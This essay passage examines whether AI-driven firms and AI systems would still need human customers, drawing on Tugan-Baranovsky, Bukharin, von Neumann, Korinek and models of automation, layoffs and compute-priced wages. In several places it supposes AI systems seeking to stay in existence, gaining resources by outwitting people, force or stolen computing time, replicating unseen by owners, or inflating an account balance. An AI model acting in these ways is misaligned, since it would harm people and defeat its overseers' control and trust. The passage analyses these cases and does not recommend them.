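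Such chains can be very long. Luxemburg's *The Accumulation of Capital* quotes the German Marxist Karl Kautsky's example of a shirt. Peasant households once grew flax and made their own linen. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of firms could contribute to one shirt, including the makers of rails and steam engines for the trains that carried the cotton. An ironworks might never deal with a shirtmaker, but it would lose orders if people stopped wearing shirts.

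Investment can grow much faster than consumer demand. In the US government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8%, business investment at 12.7%, and investment in computers and other information equipment at 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). A new data centre counts towards GDP even if nobody has yet bought an insurance policy from a company that uses it. But its owner expects rent from an AI company, which expects fees from an insurer, which expects premiums from households. If households never pay those premiums, the owner stops building.

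Even if all of an AI company's money ultimately comes from people, it may come from only a few of them. A company that sold only to armies and yacht makers would still depend on people for its revenue, but it could do without nearly everyone else. The dependence argument would then give it a reason to look after governments and the rich.

### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, who worked in the Russian Empire, argued in the 1890s that an economy could grow while people consumed less and less. Marxists of the time were debating whether capitalism would run out of buyers, since it kept its workers poor and replaced them with machines. Tugan-Baranovsky thought it would not, because running machines also creates demand for goods. A worker who loses a job to a machine buys less bread, but the machine's owner buys coal, lubricating oil and eventually another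 machine.

Suppose firms sell $100 million of goods a year, half of it food and clothing for workers and half of it machinery and fuel for other firms. If the firms replace half of the workers, sales of food and clothing fall by $25 million. Total sales stay the same if the firms spend $25 million more on machinery and fuel. Some producers would have to switch from consumer goods to machinery and fuel, and Tugan-Baranovsky accepted that this change could go wrong. In his theory, crises happen when industries grow out of proportion to one another, and poverty by itself does not cause them.

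Tugan-Baranovsky took the argument to its limit in a passage that Bukharin (1925) quotes at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. In it, machines replace every worker except one, who runs them all. The working class has gone, and the machines make consumer goods for the capitalists and build more machines. If the capitalists prefer to save, the economy makes even fewer consumer goods and uses coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, year after year, until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might seem "utter nonsense" but insisted it was true.

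Marx had drawn up tables to show how industries could buy one another's output as an economy grew. Tugan-Baranovsky copied the tables with new figures, found that everything in them was sold, and took this as proof that real economies could work the same way. Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German revolutionary and economist, replied that he had proved it only on paper, where such growth could go on until the ink and paper ran out.

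Tugan-Baranovsky also had real evidence, since mining and machine-making were growing faster than the industries that served consumers. Luxemburg accepted this but explained it differently. As people become more productive, they need less time to turn materials into finished goods and spend a larger share of their time making materials and tools. She expected the same change to come even faster in a socialist economy that produced only for human needs. Her point also applies to the AI boom. If spending on computers grows ten times as fast as consumer spending, that may only mean that people's insurance policies and films now take more computing to produce.

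Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, argued that every chain of production ends in something that a person eats, wears or otherwise uses. A new machine in a textile mill uses coal, but it also turns out more linen, which somebody has to buy. Expanding the early stages of the chain without finding buyers for the final goods would, he thought, lead to a devastating collapse. He added that digging the extra coal for the machines would take more miners, who buy food and clothes.

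That left the case in which coal and iron really were used only to produce coal and iron. Bukharin thought this would be production in name only, and that the last worker might as well be ordered to "spit at the ceiling all day long". But he conceded that such an economy could never produce too much of everything, because too much iron would mean too little coal.

Most of Bukharin's reply fails if machines have goals of their own. He found the closed circle pointless because nobody in it ate or wore anything. For an AI that wanted to stay in existence, iron for repairs would be the end of the chain, as food is for a person. Robots could dig the extra coal without buying bread, and no linen would go unsold because none would be made. His concession about the seesaw then supports Tugan-Baranovsky, because it means that a closed economy of machines would not collapse for lack of customers.

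The goals can be simple. A standing instruction to expand, which a person wrote and nobody withdrew, would be enough to keep coal and iron in demand.

Bukharin's warning about collapse still applies to a partly automated economy. As long as most factories make cars and clothes for people, they will fail if people can't pay, and so will the AI companies that sell to those factories. Luxemburg's objection also still holds, because a table in which everything sells does not explain why any firm would choose to buy the machines.

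### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the arithmetic of an economy that reinvests everything it makes, in a paper published in German in 1937 and in English in 1945. The simplest case has a single product. If 100 machines build 30 new ones a year while 10 wear out, there are 120 machines after one year, 144 after two and about 620 after ten. The stock grows by 20% a year without anyone buying a machine for any other use.

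With more than one product, the proportions matter. Suppose coal and iron are the only goods, and each takes a year to produce.

| To produce | Coal used | Iron used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ton of coal | 0.4 tons | 0.2 tons |
| 1 ton of iron | 0.4 tons | 0.6 tons |

An economy that starts with 80 tons of coal and 80 tons of iron can use all of it to produce 100 tons of each. It then has 25% more of both and can repeat the process on a larger scale. If it had started with 80 tons of coal and 120 tons of iron, it could still have produced only 200 tons in total, because it would have run out of coal. This example illustrates Tugan-Baranovsky's condition about proportion.

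Von Neumann's model allows any number of goods and several ways of making each one. It finds the combination of methods with the largest growth factor α for which

output of each good ≥ α × amount of that good used

In the example α is 1.25. The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same basic idea.

Von Neumann's model includes workers only as part of the production process. Their food and clothing are inputs, like fodder for horses, and everything produced beyond these necessities is reinvested. Spending by people who don't work would bring a shop income, but in this model it slows growth. If people consumed 10 of the first 100 tons of coal and 10 of the first 100 tons of iron, the next year's output would be 112.5 tons of each instead of 125, so growth would be half as fast.

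The model therefore proves that production without consumers is possible, provided machines can make enough of everything they need. It doesn't explain why anyone would set up such an economy, because von Neumann assumed that all the surplus would be reinvested. It also leaves out natural limits. An economy that grew by 25% a year would need almost ten times as much land and ore after a decade.

### Korinek's model of people and machines

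In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek adds the natural limits and treats both people and machines as entities that use up resources and do work, whereas ordinary economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects they own. In his model, people use food and housing, machines use electricity and spare parts, and both can multiply if they get more than they need to maintain themselves.

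The main equation is

*X*ₕ + *X*ₘ = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *X*ₕ, *X*ₘ | the total output that humans and machines absorb |
| *L*ₕ, *L*ₘ | the total work that humans and machines supply |
| *A*ₕ, *A*ₘ | how productive each kind of work is |
| *T* | a factor that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy |
| *F* | the production function, which gives the output from any combination of work and *T* |

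The left side of the equation is what everyone uses, and the right side is what everyone makes. If there are *N*ₕ people and each absorbs *x*ₕ, together they absorb *X*ₕ = *x*ₕ*N*ₕ, and the same holds for machines. Korinek uses it to find every combination of human and machine populations that the economy could support permanently. He calls the line through these combinations the absorption frontier.

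When machines are not very productive, they compete with people for output. Suppose a person and a machine each need 10 units of output a year. If an extra machine adds only 6 units, it uses 4 that people could have had, so five extra machines mean the economy can support two fewer people. If machines improve until an extra one adds 15 units, it produces the 10 it needs and 5 more, so two extra machines can support another person. Korinek calls this stage symbiosis.

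The fixed supply of land and energy limits how far this can go, because each new machine that shares it adds less than the last. Once an extra machine adds less than the 10 units it uses, machines and people compete again, even though each machine is better than earlier ones were.

"Symbiosis" sounds like mutual need, but in Korinek's model it describes only what machines can do for people. Whether people do anything for machines depends on a separate comparison. A person who uses 10 units and adds 12 leaves 2 for the machines, while one who adds 6 costs them 4. In the second case the machines would have more if the person were gone, which is the situation Ajeya Cotra calls supremacy. The equation can hold with no people at all:

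*X*ₘ = *F*(0, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*)

In a machine-only economy, machines produce for other machines, with no human workers or consumers. Such an economy can last if the machines make at least enough to replace themselves. Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible", and that the machines would not need consciousness to run it.

The economy's position on the frontier depends on who controls the resources. Machines could gain resources legally by starting out with some, by being more productive than people, or by saving more patiently. They could also gain them by outwitting people or by force. Korinek gives the example of a computer virus, which takes resources outside the market by using other people's computers without paying and without being aware of anything.

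Korinek's main concern is that machines could outbid people for land and energy. This may push ordinary people below subsistence, the income they need to stay alive, as Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains. No machine has to be hostile for this to happen. In 2018, Korinek suggested that it might already have begun, citing rising wages for programmers, rising land prices in Silicon Valley, and labour's falling share of income. These trends fit his model, but a boom in software that people wanted to buy would also have made programmers and office space expensive.

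### Could markets lead to a machine-only economy?

Von Neumann and Korinek show that an economy could run without human customers, but not that ordinary buying and selling would lead to one. Ely and Szentes (2023) describe a model in which it does, summarised in Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). In this model, AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than they should, and nobody can reliably tell them from the others. Similarly, farmers sow weeds along with their crop when the weeds' seeds look like grain.

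Prices would normally direct resources to the machines that served people best, but in this model they can't because a mutant looks like any other machine. The mutants spread until AI produces only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. This happens in every stable outcome of the model, even though the people in it never choose to stop consuming.

The result depends on how well owners can inspect their machines. A factory owner whose robots kept making robots instead of cars would notice the lack of cars. But if the robots sold their output to other robot makers, the accounts would look healthy, and the owner might see no reason to interfere.

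In *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (July 2025), the blogger ralphmao describes how companies could create an economy that runs without human customers by pursuing profit. The blogger first asks why investment booms always end, since companies could in principle keep investing and sell to each other if consumers stopped buying. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all had periods when investment drove rapid growth, but none of those periods lasted.

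According to the essay, investment stops when it no longer earns a return, and until now only people could sustain those returns. A car makes a steel mill more productive only through the people it transports, who invent things and start businesses that raise productivity everywhere. If AI could also invent and spread improvements, spending on AI could sustain returns instead. National accounts already classify such spending as investment or as a business cost, so GDP could grow quickly while households bought less.

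In the essay's scenario, companies lay off staff and small businesses fail. New companies serve AI developers instead of consumers, and eventually AI-run companies trade mainly with one another. The owners gain at first, but their shares are worth something only as long as others respect their ownership.

The argument is right about returns but gives too little weight to what people want for themselves. A pensioner's holiday does nothing for productivity, yet hotels and airlines earn a return from it. People buy things mainly to enjoy them, and companies profit from those sales whether or not the buyers ever invent anything. The better conclusion is that investment needs some buyer who can pay. People have been the final buyers because nothing else had both money and wants.

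ralphmao lists signs that the change has begun, including high unemployment alongside strong growth, a falling household share of GDP, and profits that come from sales to other businesses. The US figures for late 2026 don't show consumers dropping out, since their spending was still growing briskly. Investment was growing more than three times as fast, but an ordinary boom would look the same.

### AI agents as buyers

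In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff (2025) imagines AI agents earning cryptocurrency by doing jobs for companies and spending it on energy, memory, network access and processing power. The companies selling these things would have no reason to care whether their customers were human, any more than they care now about people they never meet. Rushkoff presents this as the vision of technology billionaires and doubts that current technology can deliver it.

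AI agents now buy things, but mostly with someone else's money and for someone else's purposes. Hadfield and Koh use the term "proxy consumers" for agents that research, recommend or buy products on a person's behalf. Their purchases are therefore not evidence that a machine-only economy is forming. Self-funding agents are closer to being customers because they pay for their own servers, but their income still comes from people and companies.

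Proxy consumers could still weaken the protection people get as customers. A seller dealing with a person's agent has to satisfy the agent, which may be wrong about what the person wants. Small random errors would largely cancel out across millions of buyers. But if many agents had the same bias, or if sellers learned to manipulate them, prices would stop reflecting what people want, as Hadfield and Koh point out. A company could then stop caring whether people liked its product, even though it still depended on their money.

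AI companies, which use AI to help build AI, are the closest parallel to Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express. The company's computing costs equaled 55% of its revenue in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Some of that computing was used to train new models. thezvi reads Anthropic's IPO filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI do the work of improving AI.

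AI is thus helping to produce more AI, but customers pay for it. If they stopped paying, Anthropic would have to rely on its savings and whatever investors would still give it. To do without customers, it would need suppliers of chips and electricity that wanted something an AI could provide without human buyers.

### What the money is for

An AI company earns dollars from people who want its services. A power company accepts those dollars because its staff and shareholders can spend them on food, houses and holidays that other people provide. If every person disappeared, the dollars in the AI company's account would be worthless unless other machines accepted them.

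An AI that wants money only to buy compute, meaning chips, servers and electricity, would stop needing human customers once it could get compute another way. If it owned a solar farm, a data centre and a factory that made spare parts, it could run on them without selling anything. It might also trade with other machines, for example by designing chips for an AI that ran a chip factory in exchange for some of the chips. Or it could steal computing time. In each case its goal would be the same, but it would no longer have a reason to please human customers.

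Savings can also let a company or an AI run without customers for a time. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, its $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments would pay for about seven years of computing without any sales. Its costs are rising too fast for it to try this, but an AI with modest needs and a large fund could do without customers for decades. It would still need suppliers, and therefore the people who work for them and an economy in which its money has value.

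An owner who wants profit in order to live well uses it to pay other people for a house, food and travel. If the owner's machines could build the house, grow the food and fly the plane, the owner could have all of this without selling anything to anyone. Tugan-Baranovsky imagined capitalists who lived like this, supplied by machines that a single worker kept running.

Customers would matter for longer to an AI that wanted as much money as possible for its own sake. It could not replace them with a solar farm, because the farm would earn nothing unless somebody bought the electricity. But the buyers could be governments or companies run by other AIs, and the AI would gain nothing from people who had no money left. If its goal was only a larger number in an account, it might also find changing the number easier than earning the money.

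Most businesses will probably lose their need for human customers gradually, if they lose it at all. A company that gets 95% of its income from sales to people, directly or through other firms, would go bankrupt without them. If its sales to machines grew until people accounted for only 5% of its income, losing them would cost it about as much as a bad year. It might still prefer to keep them, but it would lose less than before by neglecting them, overcharging them or letting them become poor.

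An AI does not gain a reason to harm customers just because it no longer needs them. Rushkoff hopes people would be better off if the machine economy left them behind, because investors would lose interest in food and housing, and communities could share both. This could work if the two economies used different resources, but Rushkoff expects both to need energy, and in Korinek's model they share the fixed factor *T*. A machine-only economy that kept growing would compete with people for land and electricity, and people would have nothing to sell that it needed.

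## Whether businesses that need customers protect them

The union leader Walter Reuther claimed that he once talked with a company official about whether robots would pay union dues or buy cars. In the popular version of the story, Henry Ford II is showing Reuther around a highly automated car factory in the 1960s and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy his cars. Garson O'Toole, who researches quotations, found that Reuther placed the conversation in the early 1950s and that the official was unnamed. The earliest evidence is from a union conference on automation in November 1954. O'Toole's findings appear in a mailing-list post by Lighter (2014), *Quote in the News*.

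In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, Robert Reich (2026), a former US labour secretary, asks the same question about AI. He expects AI to destroy millions of jobs, and he expects shorter working weeks to mean lower pay. AI companies are worth little if nobody can afford what they sell, so he hopes their leaders will realise how much they need a public with money to spend.

This is a good argument about business as a whole, but a weaker one about any particular business. Suppose a carmaker with a tenth of the market replaces a worker with a robot. The worker then buys fewer cars, but nine tenths of the lost sales would have gone to other carmakers. The carmaker that replaced the worker keeps all the savings on wages. Economists call the other carmakers' loss a demand externality.

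### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an industry of identical firms that can replace workers with AI. AI costs less than a worker, but each further task is harder to hand over than the last. Laid-off workers recover part of their income through new jobs or benefits and spend less than before. Every firm can foresee all of this.

| Symbol | Meaning |
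|---|---|
| *s* | what a firm saves by automating one task |
| *l* | the sales that the whole industry loses as a result |
| *N* | the number of firms |
| *k* | how quickly automation gets harder |

A firm automates until the saving on the next task no longer covers the difficulty of automating it plus the firm's own share of the lost sales, *l*/*N*. The share of its tasks that it automates is therefore

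(*s* − *l*/*N*) / *k*

If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count all the lost sales and automate only

(*s* − *l*) / *k*

In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage *w*, so *s* is 0.7*w*. Workers recover 30% of any income they lose and spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry half of 0.7*w* in sales, and *l* is 0.35*w*. The table sets *k* equal to *w*. Its last column gives the extra profit compared with no automation, as a percentage of the original wage bill.

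| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Fall in workers' income | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 24.5% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 36.8% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 46.6% | 1.2% |
| Very many | 70% | 49% | 0% |

The joint optimum is 35% however many firms there are. With very many firms, lost sales and the cost of automating cancel out the whole saving on wages. The owners are then no better off than they would be without AI, and the workers have lost about half their income.

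A firm that kept its staff would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would also give up the savings from automating. Its best choice is to automate, whatever its rivals do. So even if every AI executive agreed with Reich's column, each would still have a reason to automate too much.

Better AI makes the problem worse in this model. If AI also lets a firm produce more, each firm expects to take customers from its rivals and automates further. When all firms do this, none of them gains customers. Falling wages slow automation by reducing what firms save by replacing workers, but they also leave the remaining workers with less to spend.

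### A single dominant seller

A single seller has no rivals to share the loss, so its need for customers restrains it. It automates 35% of its tasks, while ten competitors would automate 66.5%. The same restraint would apply to one AI that ran all ten firms for their joint profit, but not to ten copies of that AI that each worked for a different owner.

The single seller still cuts workers' income by about a quarter, because it protects its customers only as far as doing so is profitable. This protection weakens as AI gets cheaper. The seller would keep all its workers if AI cost 80% of the wage, because the saving on each task would be less than the lost sales, but it would automate 65% of its tasks if AI cost nothing.

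Automation also depends on how much workers buy from their employer. If they spent all their wages on its products, a single seller whose AI cost 30% of the wage would again automate nothing, since it would lose as much in sales as it saved in wages. A call centre that serves only foreign customers gets none of its wages back as sales, so it would automate 70% of its tasks even if it had no competitors.

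Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out strategic pricing, so their model doesn't cover the other ways a dominant seller can harm its customers. For example, a monopolist that kept people in work might still overcharge them.

### Why most remedies fail in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies. The table applies their formulas to the example with ten firms.

| Remedy | Tasks automated | Joint optimum |
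|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| The same basic income for everyone | 66.5% | 35% |
| A tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises recovered income from 30% to 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Workers receive all the profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 52.5% in those five | 35% |
| A tax of 0.315*w* on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises everyone's spending by a fixed amount, whether or not a firm automates another task, so it doesn't affect the firm's decision. A tax on profits takes the same share of whatever the firm earns, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining narrows the gap because workers who find good new jobs keep spending, which makes automation less harmful to other firms.

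Profit-sharing returns some money to the industry, but workers spend half of it elsewhere. No firm would offer it voluntarily, because each dollar of profit the firm gave up would bring in only a few cents of extra sales. Firms could agree to limit automation, but each could earn more by quietly breaking the agreement, and rivals can't easily see how much work a firm has automated.

The automation tax works because it charges each firm *l*(1 − 1/*N*) for every task it automates, which equals the sales the other firms lose as a result. The firm then bears the full loss from automating, as a single seller would. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds skill erosion to the model and gets the same tax, provided all firms automate equally. The tax would be harder to collect than to calculate, because the government would have to measure automated tasks and firms might move the work abroad.

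A basic income fails only in the sense that it doesn't slow automation. It could still keep people out of poverty, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't claim that their result applies to every version of it. The tax does reduce automation, but only to the level that is best for the owners. Workers would still lose a quarter of their income unless they received some of the revenue.

### Firms that do better with people

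In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) argue that automation is not always each firm's best choice. They consider services in which a firm earns more from each additional customer with human staff than with AI, for example because staff check the work or tailor it to the client. Staff are a fixed cost, whereas a firm that rents AI pays only when it has orders. Keeping staff is therefore profitable when demand is high but not when it is low.

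Suppose each design studio in a city has a monthly payroll of $100,000, and automation would save half of it. A fully staffed studio earns an extra 25 cents for every dollar of local demand. Demand per studio is $150,000 from outside plus 80% of what the average studio pays in wages.

| What the other studios do | Demand per studio | Extra earnings from a full staff | Cost of keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|
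| Keep their staff | $230,000 | $57,500 | $50,000 |
| Automate | $190,000 | $47,500 | $50,000 |

A studio does best to keep its staff if the other studios keep theirs, and to automate if the others automate. Both outcomes can last, and firms may end up in the worse one just because they expect the others to automate. Banerjee and Wang find that this can happen even when wages fall in response to layoffs. Temporary support for employment might then be enough to move the city back to the better outcome.

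This is more hopeful for the dependence argument, because firms that expect good sales choose to keep people. But they do so only while the staff earn their extra 25 cents, and that advantage shrinks as AI gets better at working alone. In Banerjee and Wang's numerical illustration, the most autonomous uses of AI make automation a firm's best choice whatever other firms do. The result is then the one Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe.

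### *Robots Are Us*

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes a slower kind of damage, which takes generations. In its model, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Some write software, which combines with machinery to produce goods, and others provide services that need people. At first, no software lasts from one generation to the next, but after a breakthrough, 70% of it does.

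At first programmers are in demand, and wages rise by 7.6%. But old software accumulates and does the work that new programmers would have done. In the main simulation, national income peaks at 7.8% above its original level and ends up 4.2% below it. Wages end up 24.8% lower.

The abstract of the 2017 version of *Robots Are Us* attributes the decline to the way "smart machines undermine their customer base". This is a little misleading, because the model's economy sells everything it produces. Income falls because young workers' savings pay for the machinery, and workers with low wages save less. Some of their savings also go into owning old software. After six generations there is over 50% more software but 65% less machinery.

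The result therefore depends heavily on how much people save. In the main simulation they save 20% of their income. If they save 85%, national income ends up 16.8% higher than before the breakthrough and wages only 2.2% lower.

The model also assumes that people leave nothing to their children. Laurence Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, defends this as realistic, though he says that journals kept rejecting the paper as too conjectural. In the model, people who are young when the breakthrough happens end up 14.2% better off, while those born much later end up 16.5% worse off. Those who gain most die before the worst of the damage arrives, so they have no selfish reason to prevent it. Benzell and colleagues propose taxing the skilled workers who gain and investing the money in machinery.

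An AI that owned machinery and expected to exist for centuries might behave differently. Benzell and colleagues point out that income would not fall in this way if savers lived for ever, because a shortage of machinery would raise the return on it and they would invest more. Such an AI might keep production up to protect its investments, but it would have no more reason than any other owner to pay people whose work it didn't need.

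### Could someone else buy the products?

Some of the money that firms save by laying off workers goes to owners, who may spend it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas account for this spending, but it makes little difference in the example. If owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, ten firms would still automate 63.6% of their tasks.

Rich owners may also spend much less of an extra dollar than workers do. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. If machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing and the owners buy 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, but nobody would pay for the rest.

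In a numerical version, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Because workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners only 20, the economy shrinks by almost half. Imas thinks this is probably too extreme to happen. Owners might want new things, such as life-extending treatments, or invest their savings in new products, and governments would probably step in before the economy shrank.

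These objections are good news for businesses but not necessarily for workers. In Imas's example, the economy would stay the same size if spending that doesn't depend on income roughly doubled, but workers would still receive only 5% of income. Sales to machines could likewise keep businesses going without raising workers' incomes.

New jobs would help workers more directly. An essay from the investment firm a16z, reported in Fortune (2026), argues that people who fear mass unemployment wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work to do. When something gets cheaper, the essay argues, people find new things to want, which creates new kinds of work. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones and about 40% if no new tasks appear. Kotlikoff doubts that the new tasks will go to people, since AI can increasingly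 invent and perform them itself.

Governments and central banks can also keep demand up. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), the same demand externality can cause a slump, but low interest rates can turn it into a boom in which workers eventually consume more than before. Low rates can also cause inflation and may not be enough if demand is very weak, so Fornaro and Wolf recommend subsidising employment as well. They don't claim a slump is likely. In their model, policy protects workers, while firms keep automating to cut costs.

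### Jobs and spending in 2026

Some companies are already laying people off because of AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. They suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs as a sign of the trap, because cheaper technology would normally raise profits. They accept that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough for this test. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that US unemployment was fairly steady.

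The top 10% of Americans by income accounted for 45.8% of US consumer spending in 2025, according to Moody's Analytics figures in Advisor Perspectives (2026). The Minneapolis Fed notes that some people doubt Moody's estimates. But if they are about right, and everyone else cut their spending by a tenth, businesses would lose 5.4% of their sales to consumers. The top 10% could make up for this by spending about 12% more. Discount shops would lose sales and expensive hotels would gain them, but businesses as a whole would sell as much as before.

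AI could also take away the incomes of these big spenders. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) attributes about 59% of US consumer spending to the top fifth of earners, a group that includes many of the office workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Owners' gains may not replace that spending. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gives an illustrative figure of only 1.6 cents of extra consumption for each dollar AI adds to share values. If AI replaced well-paid lawyers and programmers, businesses would therefore lose some of their best customers. But a law firm that replaced its junior lawyers would lose almost none of its clients, because junior lawyers rarely hire law firms.

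## Whether people are worth trading with once compute is cheaper

Some economists expect people to have plenty of work even if AI becomes better than them at every job, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a job if it gives up less than others do by doing it, which can be true even of a party that is worse at everything. This is the strongest economic argument that people will remain useful, but it depends on the price of compute.

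### Why a better worker might not get the job

The economist and blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from his deals. Smith then imagines an amount of compute that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. Together they produce $2,200 if the compute does the engineering and the person sees the patient, but only $1,000 if the compute sees the patient and the person has nothing else to do. Society is therefore better off with the human doctor, even though the compute would be better at the job.

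Smith's argument holds only if something limits AI that doesn't limit people, such as a shortage of compute or a law restricting how much land and energy data centres use. Many readers missed this condition, and he stressed it when he reposted the essay in 2026. He favours some law limiting data centres because he thinks the main economic danger is that AI will take the land and energy people need. But he also thinks compute may stay scarce without one, since the cost of a new chip factory has doubled about every four years.

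Technologists often reply that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, and those uses compete for the compute.

This answer works only if people can't easily build more compute. In Smith's example, the $2,000 matters because the hospital has to take its compute away from an engineer. If the hospital could rent the same amount elsewhere for $50, the engineering would continue, and the AI appointment would yield $950 after rent, compared with at most $200 from the human doctor.

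### Ten cents an hour

Suppose an hour of compute costs $1 and can either write 100 units of code or file 10 documents. A person can write one unit of code or file one document in an hour.

| | Code per hour | Documents per hour | Code given up per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The person gives up less code than the AI does for each document filed, so they have the comparative advantage in filing. An hour of human filing frees six minutes of compute, which the AI can use to write ten units of code.

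Nobody will pay the person more than those six minutes are worth. In general,

highest hourly wage = price of an hour of compute × hours of compute needed to do the same work

If companies can build as much compute as they want at $1 an hour, the person can earn at most $0.10 an hour, or $1 for a ten-hour day. If subsistence costs $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, the person can't live on that wage, despite having a job and a comparative advantage.

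If companies can't build more compute, they bid up the price of existing compute until it equals the value of what that compute can produce in its most valuable use. With code worth $2 a unit, an hour of compute would be worth $200, and the filing clerk could earn up to $20 an hour.

| Price of an hour of compute | Highest hourly wage | Highest pay for ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.10 | $1 |
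| $3 | $0.30 | $3 |
| $20 | $2 | $20 |
| $200 | $20 | $200 |

The clerk on $0.10 an hour is poorer in some respects but can afford more code. Someone working alone could produce one unit of code in an hour, and $0.10 now buys ten. But people also need food and housing, and $1 a day would be just enough if AI cut the cost of those by two thirds as well.

### How long compute might stay scarce

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives the same ceiling for a whole economy in which AI can do all work and compute keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work that growth requires, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, which might include hospitality and crafts. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

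This seems to contradict the textbook picture, in which each side specialises. Restrepo's explanation is that if only people did some essential job, that job would hold back the economy as everything else grew, so it would be worth putting compute into it. People might keep some supplementary jobs to themselves, but only because they did them for less than the compute would cost.

Restrepo estimates that a human brain can do roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains can do at most about 10²⁸. Computers might one day reach 10⁵⁴, and nearly all income would then go to the owners of compute. But *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at only about 10²². All human brains together have at least 800 times that capacity, so AI capacity would have to double between ten and twenty times to catch up. The comparison is crude,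 since an AI may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain for the same job, but it suggests that Smith's condition could hold for years.

People could stay worth trading with longest for physical work. They see, walk and handle objects easily, but computers need enormous amounts of processing to do the same. If an hour of plumbing took 30 hours of compute at $1 each, a plumber could earn up to $30 an hour. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* concludes that people could keep such jobs indefinitely if the supply of compute stopped growing.

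A fixed number of chips would not by itself protect wages. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows that compute stays expensive only while the amount of work it can do limits production. Better software can also lower the highest wage a person could earn. If a new program filed a document in one minute instead of six, and compute still cost $200 an hour, the clerk's highest wage would fall from $20 to about $3.30, even if no one made another chip.

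A decade of rising wages might be poor evidence that people will stay valuable. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), automation at first raises wages, because people still do tasks that the machines' output depends on. Wages can then collapse as machines take over the last of those tasks.

### Land and energy

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market the AI economy has to pay them at least that much. But the zone would need land and energy, and workers would have to outbid the data centres for both. Restrepo expects AI to ease these shortages. Even if it didn't, he says, the total of wages and income from land would still rise. That would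 help landowners more than their tenants.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks land and energy will decide the matter in the long run. He uses a standard formula for a country's output,

*Y* = *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b* *W*^*c*

where *L* is labour, including AI workers, *K* is machinery and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. If labour and machinery both grow *m*-fold while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of *m*^(−*c*). With *c* at 0.1, a thousandfold increase would halve wages. Technology would have to become twice as productive just to keep them level.

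Barnett thinks better technology could offset the fall in wages, and even raise them, for many years, but not for ever, because physics limits how good technology can get. He guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. In an economy of people, wages can't stay that low, because workers die and the survivors' labour becomes scarcer, which raises wages. If AI can replace the workers who die, labour doesn't become scarcer, so nothing pushes wages back up.

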